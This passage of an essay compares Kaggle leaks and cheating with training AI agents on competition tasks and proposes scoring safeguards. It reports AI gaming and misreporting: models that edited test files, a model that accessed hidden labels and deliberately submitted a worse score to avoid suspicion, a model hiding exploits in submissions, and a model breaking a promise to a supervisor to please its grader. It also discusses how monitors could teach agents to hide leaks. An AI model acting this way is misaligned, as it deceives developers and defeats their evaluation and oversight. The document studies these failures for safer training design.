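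Other developers have concentrated on supplying tasks. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) provides an environment in which agents can practise machine-learning engineering and receive feedback after each action. *MLExpert* (2026) and *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describe pipelines that convert old Kaggle competitions into training tasks with hidden test sets. *Sage-A1.5* excludes competitions that are in MLE-bench, which makes that benchmark a fairer test of the trained agent. Both pipelines include human review, and *MLExpert* specifies that reviewers remove tasks with unresolved faults in the labels or scoring. Removing those tasks lowers $q$ in the 100-task example, but $q$ has to fall a long way if searching takes little effort.

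### Learning to please the grader

Training can also select for working out what the grader will reward and doing it, a broader habit than looking for leaks. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A program that spins a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game is reward hacking, but it has no concept of reward. A model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because a grader would probably catch it is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

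The two are hard to tell apart from good behaviour while the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. Generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents which imply that the grader prefers one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and that users prefer the opposite.
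2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses double quotation marks.

A model that favors the grader's preference will use them more in the first copy than in the second. Stating both preferences matters because a model given only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

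Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts between the other three, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish its task without breaking the promise. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, the late version broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

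The result closest to the Kaggle question comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards for passing software tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. The documents never mentioned editing tests, yet these models followed the grader's coding preferences more than the original models did. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Rewarding one kind of exploit can therefore strengthen a general tendency to serve the grader.

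The evidence that ordinary training increases reward-seeking is more limited. It comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The effect may depend on the model, or on the length or content of its training.

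The effect may depend on how varied the training tasks are. In *Physics of RL*, a toy model of training, more diverse tasks make reward-seeking more likely to take over, even when it starts out rare. The leaks in MLE-bench show why this is plausible. Learning to open a particular log file helps an agent on one task, while learning to look for whatever gives away the answer may help it on all four tasks.

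Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could show whether a set of Kaggle tasks was teaching an agent to model data or to look for leaks.

### Veteran competitors

The nearest human counterpart to a trained agent is someone who has entered dozens of contests. Competitors learn from each private leaderboard which habits worked, and those whose habits fail tend to drop down the rankings or leave. Many veterans have learned to trust their own cross-validation over the public leaderboard.

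Meta Kaggle's paired scores make it possible to check whether this protects them. A fair comparison would take veterans and newcomers with the same public rank in the same contest and see who fell further. Without that matching, the result would mislead, because veterans are more often near the top of the public leaderboard, where luck alone makes teams likely to fall. Even with matching, a difference could come from who stays on Kaggle rather than what they learn there.

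Some veterans also look for leaks, as Perlich's team did. Private scores expose tuning to the public leaderboard but not the use of a leak, so the same reward produces both careful validation and the search for leaks. Training an agent on hidden test scores should likewise teach it to validate carefully while preserving or strengthening its use of leaks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A person caught cheating has more to lose than an agent, as Pleskov found after the PetFinder fraud. The worst that can happen to an agent's attempt is a low reward. In the 100-task example, even if developers gave 0 to every attempt they caught using a leak, using one would still raise an agent's average reward unless they caught more than 37% of such attempts. Because agents risk less, they will probably break rules more often than people. The same reasoning doesn't suggest that agents will make more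 use of leaks the rules allow, since using those doesn't hurt a competitor's reputation.

Cheats can also learn to score below the maximum on purpose to avoid getting caught, as the PetFinder team did. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the true labels and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

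Agents in training are also scored far more often on the same data. A persistent competitor may see a few hundred scores in a contest, while a developer who runs each training task a thousand times uses its hidden labels a thousand times. The results accumulate in the agent's parameters even if the agent never sees a score, which should increase overfitting to the training tasks. Agents can also probe the hidden tests within a single attempt. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this by hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions.

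Fresh tasks reduce this kind of overfitting, because memorised answers are useless on a new data set. But an agent can still learn to search for leaks, since doing so raises its scores on new tasks as long as some of them leak. A steady supply of new competitions should therefore narrow the gap between training scores and scores on similar new tasks, but not the gap between those scores and performance in real use.

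Agents in training usually have no public forum where people can report a leak, but an exploit found in one attempt can spread to all later attempts through the shared parameters. The developer learns of the exploit only by reading the logs or testing the agent. Agents also have no equivalent of the medals Kaggle awards for useful notebooks and posts. These differences suggest that exploits will last longer and that agents will produce fewer explanations other people can use.

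The source of the training reward matters most for honest validation. If the reward comes from data that the agent can score itself on repeatedly, training favours tuning to those data, and nothing corrects this. If it comes from a hidden test set, as in *MLExpert* and *Sage-A1.5*, an agent that overestimates its score because of a careless split gets a lower reward and should learn to split more carefully. But either source will reward an agent for using the column that names the giver in the pizza contest, because that column is in both the training data and the test data.

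## Which scoring rules reduce these failures?

Contest organisers have responded to these failures by hiding test data, testing on later data, limiting computing time, checking winners' code and paying for explanations. AI developers can build hidden data and time limits into a training reward because a computer can apply both without human judgement. Rewarding explanations requires a judge, whom an agent can learn to please. Most of these rules also do nothing about a leak that appears in both the training and test data.

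### Running programs on hidden data

In an ordinary competition, competitors download the test examples, so they can label them by hand, look up the answers or train on them. In a code competition, they upload a program instead. According to Packt, Kaggle gives them only some example test data and swaps in the real test set when it runs the program.

DrivenData launched its first code competition in November 2019. Gibboni (2021), in *A peek inside DrivenData's code execution competitions*, describes the procedure:

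1. The competitor trains a model at home and tests it in a copy of DrivenData's software environment.
2. The competitor uploads the model and the code that makes predictions with it.
3. DrivenData runs the code in an isolated container, which has no internet access and can read the test data but not change them.
4. The container saves the predictions and shuts down. The platform then compares them with the true labels and posts the score.

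The ban on internet access stops a program from sending the test data to its author. This procedure prevents competitors from labeling the test data by hand. Gibboni mentions a contest on cervical biopsies whose test set was small enough for a determined cheat to do this.

No study compares similar contests with and without hidden test data, so the main argument for code competitions is that entrants can't see the test examples. Entrants can still cheat if they find the answers elsewhere and can fit them in the program. The PetFinder winners included stolen answers in their code. A program can also train on the test examples while it runs.

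Organisers also have to limit what a program reports back. When a DrivenData competitor, rasyidstat, asked to download a program's predictions and processed data, the organiser refused and suggested using the logs, which have a length limit. Even without logs, a competitor could write a program that crashes if the test data have a certain property, and learn one fact from each submission. A cap on submissions limits how much a competitor can learn this way, but coarser scores, like those of the Ladder, do not prevent it.

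Developers can easily apply this rule in training by running the agent's final program on a separate machine. The labels should be on a third machine, so that neither the agent nor its program can reach them.

### Testing on later data

Some forecasting contests close entries before the events being predicted happen, so competitors cannot look up the answers. In 2021, for example, Kaggle kept rerunning entries to the trading firm Jane Street's contest on new market data for about six months after the deadline. The M5 contest was less strict, because the sales in its final test were already four years old.

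Later data also expose models that depend on conditions staying the same, as the M5 multipliers did. The drawback is that one period is a small sample, however many products it covers. Suppose a contest scores forecasts for $N$ products over $T$ days. If each day brings a shock that affects every product, with variance $\sigma_d^2$, and each product also has its own daily luck, with variance $\sigma_p^2$, the variance of the average error is

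$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{NT}$$

Adding products shrinks only the second term. Testing for a year instead of 28 days reduces the typical error from both sources by a factor of 3.6, but few sponsors want to wait a year to pay a winner.

Developers also cannot wait months for each reward during training. They can instead use past events that happened after the language model's training data end, and keep the agent offline so it cannot look them up. Each new model has more recent training data, which makes some of those events unusable, so developers need a steady supply of new ones.

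### Limiting computing time

A limit on running time makes it harder to win with an ensemble that needs too much computation to be practical. Gibboni notes that a sponsor can set the limit to match its own hardware, and that a limit helps competitors who cannot afford large computers.

The ARC Prize, an annual contest on visual puzzles, gives some idea of how much limits on computing reduce accuracy. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), each program in the 2025 contest had 12 hours on four graphics processors to solve 240 puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle. In 2024, the organisers had also run a leaderboard with much looser limits. Kaggle entries that year could use about $10 of computing, and entries to the other leaderboard could use up to $10,000 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). The top scores were 55.5% on Kaggle and 53.6% on the other leaderboard. The two leaderboards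 used different hidden puzzles, but the thousandfold difference in budget evidently did not decide the result.

Computing power can matter much more for other methods. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the 2025 puzzles from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Scores are therefore hard to compare unless the organiser fixes or reports the budget.

Limits do not always make solutions simple. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program without neural networks that processes all 240 puzzles in under five minutes. They used the remaining time to run the previous year's winning entry, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

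Kaggle has also offered separate efficiency prizes for programs that run without a graphics processor. In a 2022 contest on grading essays by English learners, the lowest value of this formula won:

$$\frac{\text{error}}{\text{baseline error}-\text{best error}}+\frac{\text{seconds}}{32{,}400}$$

Saving an hour counted as much as closing 11% of the gap between the baseline and the best entry. A prize scored this way gives some competitors a reason to build small models, but those pursuing the main prize can ignore it.

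*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a set of small games without instructions, builds efficiency into the main score. If an agent finishes a level in $a$ moves and a typical successful human tester needed $h$, the level's score is

$$\left(\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2$$

An agent that takes 100 moves where the tester took 10 gets 1%. The cap of 1.15 limits how much an agent can gain from an exploit. Without it, finishing a 20-move level in two moves would earn 100 times the normal score. The formula counts only moves, so it does not discourage long calculations between them.

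Running time is easy to include in a training reward. A fixed time limit is safer than a bonus for speed. A reward per unit of time can make exploiting leaks more attractive, and a speed bonus could do the same.

### Checking the winners' code

After an ordinary contest, DrivenData reruns the winners' code, and Gibboni writes that getting it to work usually takes several days or more. In a code competition, the organiser has already run every entry, which solves the problem of code that works only on its author's computer.

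Rerunning a program on the same test data will not expose stolen answers. The PetFinder entry would have lost its advantage on new pets, because it had no stored answers for them. A rerun on a few hundred new examples would probably have revealed the fraud before anyone received a prize.

Developers can automate such reruns during training. Reading the code is harder to automate, but they could have a monitor inspect a sample of attempts and punish cheating severely. In the earlier 100-task example, an honest attempt earned 0.60 and one that used a leak earned 0.95. If a caught attempt gets $-P$, using a leak pays unless the chance of getting caught exceeds

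$$\frac{0.35}{0.95+P}$$

A penalty of $P=1$ lowers this threshold from 37% to 18%, and $P=5$ lowers it to 6%. But false alarms do more harm when penalties are severe. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts, a penalty of 5 lowers the average honest reward by 0.11. Training would then discourage honest methods that look suspicious, and might teach the agent to hide leaks better.

### Paying for ideas in the ARC Prize

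The ARC Prize pays for explanations as well as scores. The AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded the organisation behind it to encourage open work on ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule.

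Chollet and colleagues' report covers the 2024 round, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2025 round, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) covers the 2026 round. The team and entry counts for 2026 include a second contest, on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 | 8,466 |
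| Entries | 17,789 | 15,154 | 98,208 |
| Winning score | 53.5% | 24.0% | 91.3% |
| Papers | 47 | 90 | 708 |
| Main prizes for papers | $75,000 | $75,000 | $450,000 |

Only teams that publish their code can win the ARC Prize. In 2024, MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but kept its code private, so the $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects. ARC Prize (2024) admitted that this incentive does not suit well-funded startups, which may value keeping their methods secret more than the prize.

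The requirement produced code that others used. MindsAI had pioneered test-time training on these puzzles, which adjusts a model's parameters on each puzzle's example pairs before the model answers it. The ARChitects and another group developed and published their own versions. NVARC, the 2025 winner, built on the ARChitects' entry, and Case and Danger then reused NVARC's entry. MindsAI came third in 2025, and this time its solution was public.

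In 2026 ARC Prize tightened its rule to require teams to publish their solutions before they receive official private scores, so a team cannot wait for the final result before deciding whether to share. To encourage early sharing, it also offered prizes during the contest for the best published entries so far. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the first of these in June with an agent that plays the games by writing and running code. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs also won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December, with 72.56%, so sharing its method did not prevent it from winning.

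The paper awards reward ideas that a ranking by score would miss. In 2025 the top paper won $50,000, twice the prize for the top score. It described a network with seven million parameters, tiny by current standards, that improves its answer in up to 16 steps. It solved 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The third-placed paper described an even smaller network that learns only from the puzzle it is solving. That network solved about 4% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, less than the 6.53% that took fifth place in the score contest.

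In 2026 four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen had the top score and won about $450,000 across the score and paper prizes. In the top paper, Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code.

The jump from 24% to 91% is weak evidence for the open-source rule, because AI models improved greatly that year and almost six times as many teams entered. The rise in papers may reflect larger prizes and AI writing tools more than better explanations. The chain of reused code is stronger evidence, though Kaggle winners often publish their methods without such a rule.

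### Hidden puzzles unlike the public ones

The 2024 contest returned scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles as three earlier contests, for a total of about 10,000 scores. Chollet and colleagues proposed using one set of puzzles for scores during the contest and another for the final ranking. The 2025 contest had 120 puzzles in each set.

Separate sets do not help if a model has trained on many similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Chollet and colleagues infer in their report on the 2025 round that the model's training data contained many ARC puzzles, but say they cannot measure how much this raised its score.

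For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers designed the 110 hidden games to be harder than the 25 public ones and different from them. A preliminary test suggests that software built using some games may not help on others. Researchers built software around language models using three public games, then tried it on other games. With one program, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Even with hidden games, a fair comparison requires the same software around each model. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 100% with an adapter that carries its reasoning from one move to the next.

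A developer can likewise reserve whole types of task for evaluation. But once those tasks contribute to the training reward, they are no longer unfamiliar, and the developer needs new ones.

### Can a training reward include an explanation?

ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* page lists six criteria, each worth up to five points: accuracy, universality, progress, theory, completeness and novelty. Theory means explaining why a method works, not just how. Every paper needs a working Kaggle entry, whose score determines the accuracy points.

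In 2024 the awards ignored scores. In 2026, $375,000 of the $450,000 was for papers scoring above 4.5. If 4.5 is an average, a paper needs more than 27 of the 30 points, so one with two points for accuracy cannot qualify even with full marks on everything else. The judges had only 26 days between the paper deadline and the results, so they had to review about 27 papers a day.

ARC Prize does not tell entrants their rubric scores, so they cannot keep revising a paper until the judges like it. If a language model grades an agent's explanations during training, however, every grade changes the agent, and over thousands of attempts the agent may learn to write whatever the grader scores highly.

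A developer could instead measure whether an explanation helps. One group of agents would get the explanation and a new but related data set, and another group would get only the data set. The reward would be the difference between their average scores. This takes many runs when results vary. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, measuring the difference with a standard error of half a point takes 32 runs in each group.

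Such a reward would favour useful instructions, which are not always correct explanations. To check claims about what made a method work, the developer could have the agent predict how much the score will fall without each component, then test the predictions with an ablation study. The team that came second in ARC Prize's June round built its agent with features the team could switch on and off for ablation studies. An accurate prediction shows that the agent can identify which components matter, though it may not be able to explain why.

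### A worked specification

Suppose a developer wants an agent to write a program that predicts, when a patient leaves hospital, whether the patient will be back within 30 days. The developer has records from 20 hospitals and divides them like this:

| Set | Hospitals | Discharged | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14 | January 2021 – November 2023 | The agent sees records and outcomes |
| Familiar check | The same 14, other patients | January 2021 – November 2023 | Scored once, at the end |
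| Feedback | 3 others | January – June 2024 | Guides the agent's work |
| Final test | 3 others | January – June 2025 | Scored once, at the end |

Each patient appears in only one set. Training stops in November so that all its 30-day outcomes are known before the feedback period begins.

The program predicts a probability for each patient. Its score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient came back and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. If 15% of patients come back, predicting 15% for everyone scores 0.1275.

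**Feedback.** The agent may submit 20 programs and learns only whether each beat its previous best. Twenty yes-or-no answers can lead it to at most about $2^{20}$ different programs, or one million. With 20,000 feedback patients and a 5% failure rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\times 2^{20}/0.05)}{2\times 20{,}000}}\approx 0.021$$

The margin is 0.010 for one program on an unused test set of the same size. Real errors should be much smaller than these worst cases, but 0.021 is more than a good model might gain over predicting 15% for everyone. The final test therefore needs patients whose data were not used to choose the program.

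**Leak test.** Hospital staff keep adding to a record after a patient leaves. For the final test, the developer keeps two versions of each record: a snapshot from the moment of discharge and the completed record. These invented scores show what three programs might do:

| Test | Sound program | Uses a column filled in later | Relies on habits of the 14 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar check, completed records | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.100 |
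| Final test, completed records | 0.116 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| Final test, snapshots | 0.117 | 0.140 | 0.127 |

The program that uses the later column looks excellent even at new hospitals and fails only on the snapshots. Both versions have the same patients and outcomes, so a large difference between the last two rows must come from information that staff added or changed after discharge.

A large difference between the first two rows suggests that a program relies on particular hospitals, but the new hospitals may just be harder to predict. To tell which, the developer can run a plain model that uses a few carefully checked columns. If the plain model's score hardly changes while the agent's program gets much worse, the program probably learned something specific to the original hospitals.

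If snapshots also exist for 2024, the developer should use them for the feedback set. A program that relies on later entries then gets a poor score during training, which gives the agent a reason to check when each column becomes available. The final-test hospitals should never contribute to the reward. If the developer changes the agent because of the result from those hospitals, they become another feedback set, and the next final test needs different hospitals or later patients.
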